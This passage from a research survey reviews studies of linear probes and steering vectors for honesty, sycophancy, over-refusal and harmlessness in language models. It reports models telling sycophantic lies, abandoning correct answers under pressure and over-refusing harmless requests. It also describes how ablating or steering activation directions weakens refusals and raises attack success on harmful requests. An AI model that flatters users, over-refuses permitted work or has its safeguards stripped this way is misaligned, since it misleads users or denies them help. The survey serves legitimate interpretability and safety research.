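In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) instead trained models to give wrong answers. Zolfaghari trained one version of each of five models (1.4 to 9 billion parameters) on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. Zolfaghari calls the result "synthetic dishonesty" and doesn't assume that the second version still represents the right answer.

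Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. If a probe scored three honest replies 5, 3 and 1 and two lies 4 and 0, the honest reply would score higher in 4 of the 6 honest-lie pairs, which is an AUROC of 0.67.

A control experiment shows that the near-perfect score proves little. Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes told the two versions apart with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. Any extra training of this kind seems to leave a recognisable trace. The trace differed from the honesty direction, since their average cosine similarity was below 0.05 in magnitude. But in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.038, about three times the average for random directions.

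The honesty direction also depended on wording. Its AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, even if the paraphrase only replaced words with synonyms.

Steering with this direction was inconclusive. Zolfaghari scaled it to one and two times the average activation length, used it to push the honest version of each model towards honesty or dishonesty, and measured wrong answers on 60 questions. Llama's error rate rose from 53% without steering to 80% when pushed towards dishonesty, but a push of one activation length towards honesty also raised it to 78%. Many of the steered replies were just a few repeated tokens, which can't be scored meaningfully by comparing them with a right and a wrong reference answer, as this test did. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about causation, and a vector as long as the activation is probably too large for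 a fair test.

### Truth directions from general to specific

Ying and colleagues tested how far one notion of honesty carries over to another. They built sets of true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
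- ethical, which asks whether an action is wrong

The ethical set came from an existing dataset. A language model wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the other four, and Ying and colleagues removed the poor ones by hand.

They added two sets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then asked again with a made-up biography describing the user as an expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. They matched each lie with an honest case that had the same question and biography, except that the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

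For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues count true ones as lies. That label is debatable, since telling the truth here might be better described as disobeying an instruction.

Ying and colleagues averaged the layer 33 activations over each reply and trained a logistic probe on each set. Every probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own set. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A monitor trained on plain facts would therefore miss most cases where the medical assistant gives a wrong dose to please a user.

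On the inverted lies, a probe that tracked only literal truth would rank the cases backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked only whether a reply met the user's expectations would score near 1. The actual score of 0.55 fits neither description. Conversely, a probe trained on the inverted lies scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

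A probe trained on all the data together did about as well on each set as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist even though training on one kind of data fails to find them. Their *truthfulness spectrum hypothesis* holds that a model has some directions that work for all kinds of truth, some that work for one kind, and others in between.

To find both the directions shared by all kinds of truth and those specific to one, they repeatedly erased directions in stages. They first extracted five orthogonal directions from all the data together. The first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. After removing directions shared by all or several kinds, they extracted four more for each kind separately. These were accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the rest. In another experiment, they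 used LEACE to erase the information about one kind of truth and retrained the probes. The new probes transferred well to some of the remaining kinds and failed on others, as expected if some directions are shared by only a few kinds.

The general direction may just be a sum of more specific ones. If one direction tracks factual truth and another tracks sycophantic lying, a probe that adds the two can do well on both datasets even if no later layer of the model adds them. That would explain why most of the specific directions strengthened a smaller Llama model's preference for correct answers when Ying and colleagues steered with them, while the general direction weakened it. The direction specific to sycophancy weakened it even more.

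The helpful directions mostly reinforced answers that were already right. They had almost no effect on questions where the model favoured the wrong answer. Their effect was largest, about 0.10 in log-probability, on the tenth of questions where the model most strongly favoured the right answer. They worked by making the wrong answer less likely, and barely changed the probability of the right one. Such a direction might keep the medical assistant from giving inconsistent answers about a dose it represents correctly, but it would rarely correct a dose it represents wrongly.

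Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models, which had only learned to predict text. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. In Llama 8B, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The probe directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were also less similar in the chat models. So *post-training*, which turns a base model into an assistant, seems to make the model represent sycophantic lying less like other falsehoods.

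The same shift appeared in two Qwen models, but only when the researchers penalised the probes' weights much more strongly. Ying and colleagues suggest that the shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't establish this, because post-training changes both behaviour and representations, and either could change without the other.

### Agreeing and flattering

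In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) split sycophancy into parts. They gave models prompts in which a user makes a claim, such as "I believe 18 − 12 = 5", and asks for the answer. The questions covered arithmetic and eight sets of simple facts, and the researchers kept only those that the model answered correctly without the claim. They called agreement with a false claim *sycophantic agreement* and agreement with a true one *genuine agreement*. They varied *praise*, such as "You are brilliant", independently of both.

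The direction for each behaviour is a difference in means, computed mainly in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, so the model seemed to represent only whether the reply agreed with the user. The similarity fell from around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both throughout.

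Two directions at right angles can still have a large part in common. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for whether the reply agrees and another for whether the user's claim is true. The average activations might then be:

| | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reply agrees | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Reply disagrees | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Subtracting the average of the other three groups gives a direction along (1, −1) for sycophantic agreement and one along (1, 1) for genuine agreement, where the first coordinate represents agreement and the second represents the truth of the claim. The two directions are orthogonal, yet pushing along either one makes the model agree more. If the truth coordinate were very small, they would be almost parallel. In this picture, a fall in the cosine from 0.99 to 0.07 means that the truth coordinate has grown from about 7% to 93% of the size of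 the agreement coordinate, while the signal for agreement remains.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered each behaviour separately. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change across layers in the behaviour they steered and the largest average change in either of the other two.

| Steered behaviour | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
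| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The results for praise are good evidence that models can flatter a user without agreeing and agree without flattering. The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate is weaker than it looks, because a single vector for agreeing with anything would have produced the same pattern. Before steering, the models accepted nearly every true claim and rejected nearly every false one. Genuine agreement therefore had almost no room to rise when Vennemeyer and colleagues increased sycophantic agreement, and sycophantic agreement had almost no room to fall when they reduced genuine agreement.

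A harder test, which used TruthfulQA questions with a suggested answer, avoids part of this problem. Before steering, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with false suggestions in 49.8% of its replies, so steering could raise or lower this rate. Steering sycophantic agreement affected that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The two kinds of agreement are therefore partly separable, but less so than in the controlled tests.

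In the later layers, projecting out the subspace for genuine agreement left sycophantic agreement detectable, while projecting out the subspace for sycophantic agreement lowered its detection to chance. In the early layers, projecting out the subspace for either kind of agreement made the other harder to detect, which is consistent with their directions being nearly identical there.

### Truth and resistance to pressure

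In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophancy direction with Li and colleagues' truth direction. They asked models a TruthfulQA question and then objected with a line such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" After the objection, Gemma 3 4B changed 40.7% of its initially correct answers to incorrect ones, and Llama 3.2 3B changed 51.7%.

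Sycophancy was easiest to detect in the residual stream but easiest to change in the attention heads. A probe on Gemma's residual stream identified sycophantic replies with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, but after steering with residual-stream probes, the model still reversed its answer 41.2% of the time when the user objected. Steering a small set of attention heads lowered the reversal rate to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Random changes to the heads' output also lowered Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so about a third of its improvement may be a reaction to any disturbance. The chosen heads attended unusually strongly to the user's objection, which may explain why changing their output helped the models keep their answers.

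Genadi and colleagues compared the probe vectors for truth and sycophancy in each attention head. The mean cosine similarity between the vectors was −0.22. The sycophancy vector points towards giving in to pressure, so the negative value means that the directions for truth and resistance to pressure overlap slightly. Of the 32 best heads for one probe, 32% were also among the best for the other.

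Steering showed a clearer difference between truth and sycophancy. In Gemma, the truth vectors made both first and second answers more accurate but barely changed the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. The sycophancy vectors reduced that share with little effect on accuracy. A medical assistant steered only towards truth might give the right dose more often but still retract it just as readily when challenged.

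A model can resist pressure and still use deferential language. In one example, Gemma correctly said that *Tyrannosaurus* lived closer in time to humans than to *Stegosaurus*, then changed its answer when the user challenged it. With steering, it still apologised and told the user they were "absolutely correct" to question it, but it repeated the right answer.

### Distinct representations without a selective push

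None of this guarantees that an engineer can reduce sycophancy without affecting justified agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this in a compressed version of Llama 3 8B. The model played a friend in casual conversation and said whether it agreed with an opinion. Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and "dogs are better than cats". On seven topics the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which suggests that it was agreeing with the user and had no stable view. It rejected false positions on settled facts, such as that the Earth is flat, and mostly accepted the true ones.

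The steering vector was the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement, at layer 8. Adding it lowered agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also lowered agreement with true statements by 14%, so the model became less likely to say that the Earth is round. A test with only false statements would have missed this drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

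At the same layer, the activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in different subspaces. Buchan measured their alignment on a scale from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical) and found 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. But the steering vector projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. Part of the difference between the subspaces may come from subject matter, since the sycophantic topics were mostly preferences about things like pets and drinks, while the factual ones included vaccines and the Moon landing. Vennemeyer and colleagues avoid this confound by using the same problems for true and false claims.

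In the two-coordinate example, a model represents sycophantic agreement at (1, −1) and genuine agreement at (1, 1), but subtracting the average for agreement from the average for disagreement doesn't give an engineer a vector that targets only one of them. The result is (−2, 0), because the second coordinate cancels. This vector has the same dot product with both kinds of agreement, and adding it turns both into disagreement.

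Steering along the coordinate that distinguishes sycophantic from genuine agreement doesn't help. Adding (0, 2) to sycophantic agreement moves it from (1, −1) to (1, 1), where the model represents the false claim as true and still agrees with it. A good intervention would move (1, −1) to (−1, −1) and leave (1, 1) where it is. No single vector can do both, because steering adds the same amount to every activation. An engineer could instead combine a vector with a rule that applies it only when a probe on the second coordinate indicates that the model represents the claim as false.

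Later layers can still make a uniform push act unevenly, and something like this happened in Buchan's experiment. The vector projected equally onto both kinds of agreement but reduced one far more than the other. Buchan rules out a simple difference in baseline agreement, because the model agreed 93% of the time on the sycophantic topics and 96% of the time with the true statements. But similar percentages can hide a large difference in how strong a push the model needs before it starts to disagree. With 20 replies per statement, a model that would agree 98% of the time is hard to distinguish from one that would agree 99.99% of the time, though the second needs a much stronger push.

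The damage also depended on the prompt. At half the main steering strength, agreement with true statements fell by only 3% in the casual conversation. With a neutral prompt that asked whether the model agreed, it fell from 100% to 70%. Sycophantic agreement under that prompt was only 5% before steering, so the vector did the most damage where there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Buchan suggests that the vector may also overlap with refusal directions, but he did not measure this.

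One of Buchan's possible explanations is that individual attention heads distinguish the two kinds of agreement, and that the distinction fades when the model sums their outputs into the residual stream. If so, steering the heads should be more selective than steering the residual stream. Genadi and colleagues' accuracy figures allow a rough check, because a vector that only made the model stubborn would also stop it from correcting wrong first answers. With head steering, the share of wrong first answers that Gemma corrected after an objection rose from about 24% to 39%, while Llama's share fell from 25% to 22%. Both models therefore kept most or all of their willingness to accept a justified objection, although the user in these tests only expressed doubt and never offered a correct answer.

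## Helpfulness and its overlap with harmlessness

Helpfulness is harder to locate in a model than harmlessness or honesty, because an assistant can fail to help in several unrelated ways. Suppose again that the maximum dose of a sleeping pill is 10 milligrams, and a user asks the medical assistant what the maximum is. The assistant could fail at compliance by refusing, or at relevance by writing about sleep habits and never mentioning the pill. It could also fail at detail by answering "10 milligrams" without adding that this is the limit for a whole night, or at competence by getting the number wrong. There is little reason to expect one direction to correct all four failures.

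Competence is especially hard to describe as a single direction. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it can't supply a drug dose that the model never learned. Recalling a dose also probably takes different computation from solving an equation.

Many studies measure helpfulness only as the absence of refusal. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) count a reply to a harmless request as compliant unless it opens with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". In one of their examples, a user asks how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. A modified Llama 2 7B replies that it is happy to help, then warns that removing the heads can harm the fish's health and suggests filleting them instead. This reply would count as compliant, but it contains no instructions.

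Stricter measures of helpfulness can give very different results. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to separate real answers from "pseudo-compliance", which covers partial refusals and overly cautious replies. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into refusals, safe partial answers and full answers. On 318 harmless requests that look harmful, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 4.7% but fully answered only 56.3%, so its helpfulness is 95% or 56%, depending on whether partial answers count.

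Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, measure accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which reflects competence but not willingness to answer. Joad and colleagues separate the two by evaluating refusal, over-refusal and accuracy individually.

A refusal rate also mixes different reasons for refusing. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) estimates one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for safety refusals. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, though the size of the increase varied a lot between model families. In a matched pair of requests, adding the knowledge direction made responses mention missing knowledge more, while adding the safety direction made them mention harm more. If the medical assistant has no information about a drug, saying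 so is honest, but a test that treats every refusal as unhelpful would give a better score to an assistant that invents a dose.

### Contrast data for a helpfulness direction

Researchers compute a helpfulness direction by contrasting helpful replies with unhelpful ones, so what the direction represents depends on the kind of unhelpful reply they choose. If the unhelpful replies are refusals, subtracting their mean activation from that of the helpful replies gives a refusal direction with its sign reversed. Comparing this direction with a harmlessness direction would then mostly compare two measures of refusal.

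The closest thing to a helpfulness vector is the "compliance" vector in *Steering Externalities* (2026), which is meant to make models more helpful. It lowered every tested model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, and moved the activations for those requests towards the activations for harmless ones. The paper concludes that the direction doesn't distinguish benign from malicious requests and broadly suppresses refusal. Using it to make the medical assistant more forthcoming about maximum doses would probably also make the assistant more forthcoming about lethal doses.

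Contrasting better answers with worse ones avoids refusals, but the answers also differ in other ways. In the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply, so a direction from these data would partly measure honesty. It could also reflect length or tone, if people prefer longer or friendlier answers. Contrasting correct answers with wrong ones would repeat the contrast that Li and colleagues used for truthfulness. No study seems to have convincingly isolated a direction for helpfulness as a whole. The best evidence concerns one part of it, the willingness to answer harmless requests that look harmful.

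### Separating false refusals from warranted ones

A user who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a computer program, but a cautious model may refuse because of the word "kill". In 2024, Wang and colleagues tried to remove such *over-refusals* without making models answer harmful requests. At each layer they computed two differences in mean activations. The vector $v$ is the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests. For $w$, they replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones from OR-Bench-Hard that look harmful and that the model tended to refuse. They used 128 requests of each kind.

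Ablating $w$ made Llama 2 7B answer all the OR-Bench-Hard requests, up from 14.8%. But it also raised compliance with harmful requests from 2.3% to 46.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the overlap before ablating:

$$w' = w - \lambda\, v\,(v \cdot w)$$

Here $v$ has length 1, and $\lambda = 1$ makes $w'$ orthogonal to $v$. Ablating $w'$ raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard to 65.6% and left compliance with harmful requests at 3.1%. The correction preserved about 60% of the original gain on harmless requests. The other 40% seems to have depended on a component that over-refusals share with warranted refusals.

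The table gives the percentage of requests that five models answered before and after full orthogonalisation and ablation. The requests in JailbreakBench are harmful, and those in the other three sets are harmless.

| Model | JailbreakBench | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest, hard subset | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 5 → 5 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 61 → 66 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 → 6 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 96 → 95 |
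| Llama 2 7B | 3 → 5 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 59 → 65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2 → 4 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 67 → 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 → 5 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 67 → 66 |

Harmful compliance rose by at most two requests out of 100, so the method mostly distinguished over-refusals from warranted refusals. The gains were small on OKTest and largest on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the training requests, so the vector may capture that dataset's style as well as over-refusal in general. The XSTest figure for Llama 2 7B is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 57.6% after the same operation.

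Orthogonality may not fully explain the improvement, since the correction also changed which layer produced the best vector. In Llama 3 8B, the most effective vectors for warranted refusals came from layer 13, while the most effective corrected vectors for over-refusals came mostly from layer 24.

Lowering $\lambda$ leaves more of the overlap in place and makes a model answer more requests of both kinds. At $\lambda = 1$, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to behead the fish. At 0.8 it gave the warning about their health, and at 0.6 it gave full instructions. As Wang and colleagues reduced $\lambda$, compliance with harmful requests stayed low in Llama 2 13B but rose faster in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The amount of overlap therefore seems to depend on the model.

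Aravindan and colleagues optimise a vector for its effects at a later layer instead of correcting its angle at one layer. They start from an ordinary refusal vector $r$ and search for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$\lVert z_v(x_{\text{harmful}}) - z_r(x_{\text{harmful}})\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z_v(x_{\text{harmless}}) - z_0(x_{\text{harmless}})\rVert^2$$

Here $z_v(x)$ is the last token's activation at a later layer when the model reads $x$ with $v$ added, and $z_0$ is the same activation without steering. The new vector should act like $r$ on harmful requests and have no effect on harmless ones. The loss accounts for any changes made to the activation by the layers between where $v$ is added and where the activations are compared.

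| | Qwen 2.5 7B: full answers to harmless requests | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success rate | Llama 3.1 8B: full answers to harmless requests | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.3% | 32.5% | 43.7% | 25.3% |
| Ordinary refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| Optimised vector | 61.3% | 27.5% | 41.0% | 20.3% |

In Qwen, the optimised vector did better than no steering on both measures, but its safety gain was almost three quarters smaller than the ordinary refusal vector's. In Llama, its result on harmful requests was halfway between those for no steering and the ordinary vector. On harmless requests, it was slightly less than halfway back from the ordinary vector's result to the unsteered one. The Llama result is much weaker evidence of separation, because adding the ordinary vector at half strength might have achieved the same.

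Over-refusals may not share a single direction. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks that contained risky text, such as translating "How do you synthesise chlorine gas at home?" into French. They counted any refusal of a harmless task as an over-refusal, regardless of the text it contained. Some developers would not count refusing the chlorine example as an over-refusal.

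Ablating a general direction for refusing harmful requests lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it lowered refusal of harmful requests even more, from 65% to 20%. Steering adapted to each task was more selective. It eliminated over-refusal and lowered refusal of harmful requests to 30%, still less than half the original rate.

Maskey and colleagues argue that over-refusal directions differ between tasks, whereas harmful refusals share one direction. All 48 over-refusals in their main dataset came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis, but they also report separate refusal directions in a larger set of 12 tasks. The average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. As with Joad and colleagues' categories, this similarity isn't good evidence of a shared mechanism, because both directions were computed by subtracting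 the same average. Their probe distinguished the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from layer 1, but they warn that it may have picked up differences in wording between the source datasets.

Over-refusal also depends on how the replies in safety training are worded. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version of the data, each refusal began with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained why, while another version kept only the explanation. Removing the stock phrase raised Llama 3.1 8B's real compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 54.1% to 53.3%. The much larger change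 in willingness to answer than in competence is another reason to doubt that helpfulness is one property.

### Safety and useful learning in the same subspaces

Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that encodes safety but nothing that makes the model helpful. If one existed, an engineer could protect it while training a model on new tasks. They tested Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Most of their experiments concern directions in a model's parameters, or *weights*, rather than its activations.

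They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its chat version. Singular value decomposition then ranked the directions of each weight matrix by how much of this alignment change they account for. Next, they fine-tuned the chat model on either mathematics problems or harmful questions with harmful answers. From each resulting weight change $\Delta$ they kept only the part in the top $k$ alignment directions:

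$$\Delta' = U_k U_k^\top \Delta$$

where the columns of $U_k$ are those directions. If the top directions were specific to safety, keeping them should preserve much of the harmful learning and little of the mathematics. As a control, Ponkshe and colleagues kept $k$ directions chosen at random from the full ranked list.

They measured mathematical ability by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by having a language model rate replies to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Keeping the top directions generally preserved more of both kinds of learning than keeping random ones, although both retained about the same share of the weight change by size. They conclude that the top directions are simply those along which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

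The table uses their scores to show, for each kind of learning, what percentage of the full fine-tuning effect remained when they kept half of the directions. For example, fine-tuning raised Llama 2 7B's mathematics accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30, and keeping the top half gave 0.26, or 60% of the gain.

| Model | Mathematics: top / random | Harmfulness: top / random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52 / 43 | 56 / 45 |
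| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 57 / 43 | 69 / 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 / 27 | 49 / 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29 / 0 | 44 / 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60 / 50 | 52 / 21 |

The top directions preserved more of both kinds of learning in every model, so they clearly aren't exclusive to safety. In Llama 2 7B, however, choosing them more than doubled the harmful effect that remained but increased the remaining mathematics gain by only a fifth. Qwen 3B shows a similar difference, so "alike" is too strong. The mathematics percentages are rough because the accuracies have only two decimal places and the gains are small. Still, the figures are consistent with some directions mattering more to safety than to mathematics without being exclusive to safety.

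Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, which is closer to how a defence would work. They fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the weight change that lay in the top alignment directions. Both harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell. Harmfulness fell at a similar rate to when random directions were removed, but accuracy fell more sharply. Mathematics accuracy is a limited measure of helpfulness here, because a medical assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness usually conflict over whether to answer a question, which a mathematics test doesn't measure.

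### Measuring the overlap

To compare whole subspaces, Ponkshe and colleagues use *mode subspace overlap*, or MSO. For each of two matrices $A$ and $B$, singular value decomposition gives the smallest set of orthogonal unit vectors that accounts for a chosen share $\eta$ of the matrix's sum of squares. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are these vectors, and there are $k_A$ and $k_B$ of them, then

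$$\mathrm{MSO} = \frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A, k_B)}$$

The numerator sums the squared cosines between every vector in one set and every vector in the other. MSO is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. Two 10-dimensional subspaces that share five directions and are otherwise orthogonal have an MSO of 0.5. The expected value for random subspaces in $d$ dimensions is $\max(k_A, k_B)/d$, or about 0.02 for two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space.

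The weight changes from mathematics training and harmful training overlapped most. The change from harmful training overlapped less with the change from alignment, even though the two affect safety in opposite ways. The procedure could explain part of this, since the mathematics and harmful changes both start from the same chat model and use the same training settings. But it can't explain why, when Ponkshe and colleagues did the safety training themselves with the same settings, the safety change overlapped far more with the mathematics change than with the harmful one.

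To compare activations, they took 5,000 competition problems from MATH and 5,000 harmful prompts each from BeaverTails and ToxiGen. They recorded the activation at the last generated token in every layer, computed the MSO between datasets for a range of $\eta$, and averaged it over layers between 65% and 90% of the model's depth. They did this for the chat model and for versions fine-tuned on mathematics or on the contaminated mixture.

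Every pair of datasets overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with MATH, and sometimes overlapped less. Ponkshe and colleagues present these overlaps only as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. They found the same pattern in small Qwen models at earlier tokens, and when they replaced the MATH problems with harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals.

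They conclude from this that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs". That seems to contradict the success of linear methods for detecting harmful prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their classifier, which uses one linear harm direction per layer, on a single dataset and tested it on eight. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts it flags. Its average F1 was between 84.7 and 89.3 out of 100 in four models. On XSTest, where the harmless requests resemble harmful ones, it scored between 90.8 and 95.8, so it must have used more than alarming words.

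### Two clouds with the same main axis

A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Within each group of prompts, harmless and harmful, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because it reflects length and topic, and the second has a standard deviation of only 0.5. The harmless prompts are centred at (0, −1) and the harmful prompts at (0, 1). The two clouds have the same shape, and their centres are only 2 apart.

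In each cloud, the first axis accounts for about 99% of the sum of squares. With $\eta = 0.9$, the method keeps only that axis for both clouds, and the MSO is 1, the highest possible value. When $\eta$ is high enough for the method to keep both axes, the MSO is still 1, so it doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

But the second coordinate separates them almost perfectly, because their centres are four standard deviations apart along it. If both clouds are normally distributed, a probe that classifies a prompt as harmful whenever its second coordinate is positive will be right 97.7% of the time.

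The difference in means may not be enough to find that coordinate, because a difference in length can tilt it, as it did with the longer honest replies. If the centres were at (−2, −1) and (2, 1), a probe using the difference in means would be right only about 60% of the time. The linear discriminant analysis that Mohammad and Bayazıt use would give a vector proportional to (0.04, 8), which gives almost no weight to the first axis and is right about 98% of the time. Real activations seem less extreme than this example, because the method improved their classifier's F1 by only 0.5 to 0.8 points over the difference in means.

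Conversely, if two clouds had the same centre but one stretched along the first axis and the other along the second, their main subspaces would be orthogonal, with an MSO near 0, but every linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. Subspace overlap depends mainly on how activations vary, while a linear probe's AUROC depends on where the centres are relative to that variation.

The activation experiment found high overlap between competition mathematics and toxic statements, but a linear probe would almost certainly distinguish them, if only by subject. The overlap therefore can't mean that the model represents them alike. Ponkshe and colleagues also don't describe subtracting the average activation before measuring overlap, so any large component common to all prompts would count towards it. A safety direction could exist even if the two harmful datasets overlapped no more with each other than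 with mathematics, because a shift in the centre adds at most one dimension, which has little effect on an average over many.

Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim in an appendix, where they say their results are compatible with steering. On this reading, a particular model can have directions that strongly affect refusal, but these needn't form a subspace that encodes only safety and survives further training. The activation experiment is consistent with that claim but adds little support for it. The weight experiments are stronger evidence because they measure behaviour, and they give good reason to doubt defences that filter out whole subspaces during fine-tuning.

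The size of an edit in activation space is a poor guide to its side effects. In the example with centres at (0, −1) and (0, 1), deleting the first axis removes about 99% of the sum of squares and leaves the harm distinction intact. Deleting the second axis removes only about 1% of the sum of squares, but it erases the harm distinction and could have other effects, because later layers might also use that coordinate to determine how much detail to give or whether a warning is relevant. Wang and colleagues' uncorrected vector was also a single direction, and ablating it made Llama 2 7B answer almost half of the harmful requests.

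## What steering one objective does to the others

Like Wang and colleagues' uncorrected vector, interventions aimed at honesty can make a model answer harmful requests more often. Steering the medical assistant to state the correct maximum dose more reliably may also make it more likely to say how many pills would kill someone.

### Steering towards truth can weaken refusals

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, measured this side effect in Llama 3 8B. They first tried two existing methods for making models more truthful: Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, and TruthX, which shifts activations along a direction that an autoencoder has learned. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score, but also its attack success rate on AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests.

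The same thing happened in larger models. With inference-time intervention, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 26.0% for Llama 2 7B, 8.9% for Llama 2 13B and 20.6% for Llama 2 70B. Mahmoud and colleagues don't list unsteered rates beside these figures, but Arditi and colleagues report rates of at most 0.5% for the same three models on a different set of plain harmful requests.

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for a single direction for hallucination, which in their experiment means giving a false answer. They trained Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA questions paired with wrong answers. Training could change only the matrix $W$ through which a multilayer perceptron writes to the residual stream, and only by adding a matrix of rank 1, the product of two vectors $b$ and $a$. For any input $z$,

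$$(W + b a^\top)\,z = Wz + b\,(a \cdot z)$$

so the change always lies along $b$. Because training made wrong answers more likely, $b$ serves as the hallucination direction, and pushing against it should make the model more truthful. The table gives the results on held-out TruthfulQA questions and on both sets of harmful requests.

| Steering strength | TruthfulQA accuracy | Attack success, AdvBench | Attack success, StrongReject |
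|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (towards hallucination) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0 (no steering) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| −1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| −2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| −3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| −4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| −5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Attack success rose much faster than accuracy as steering got stronger. Steering at −2 raised accuracy by 1.2 points and attack success on AdvBench by 1.4 points. Going from −2 to −3 raised accuracy by another 4.6 points and attack success by another 25.7 points.

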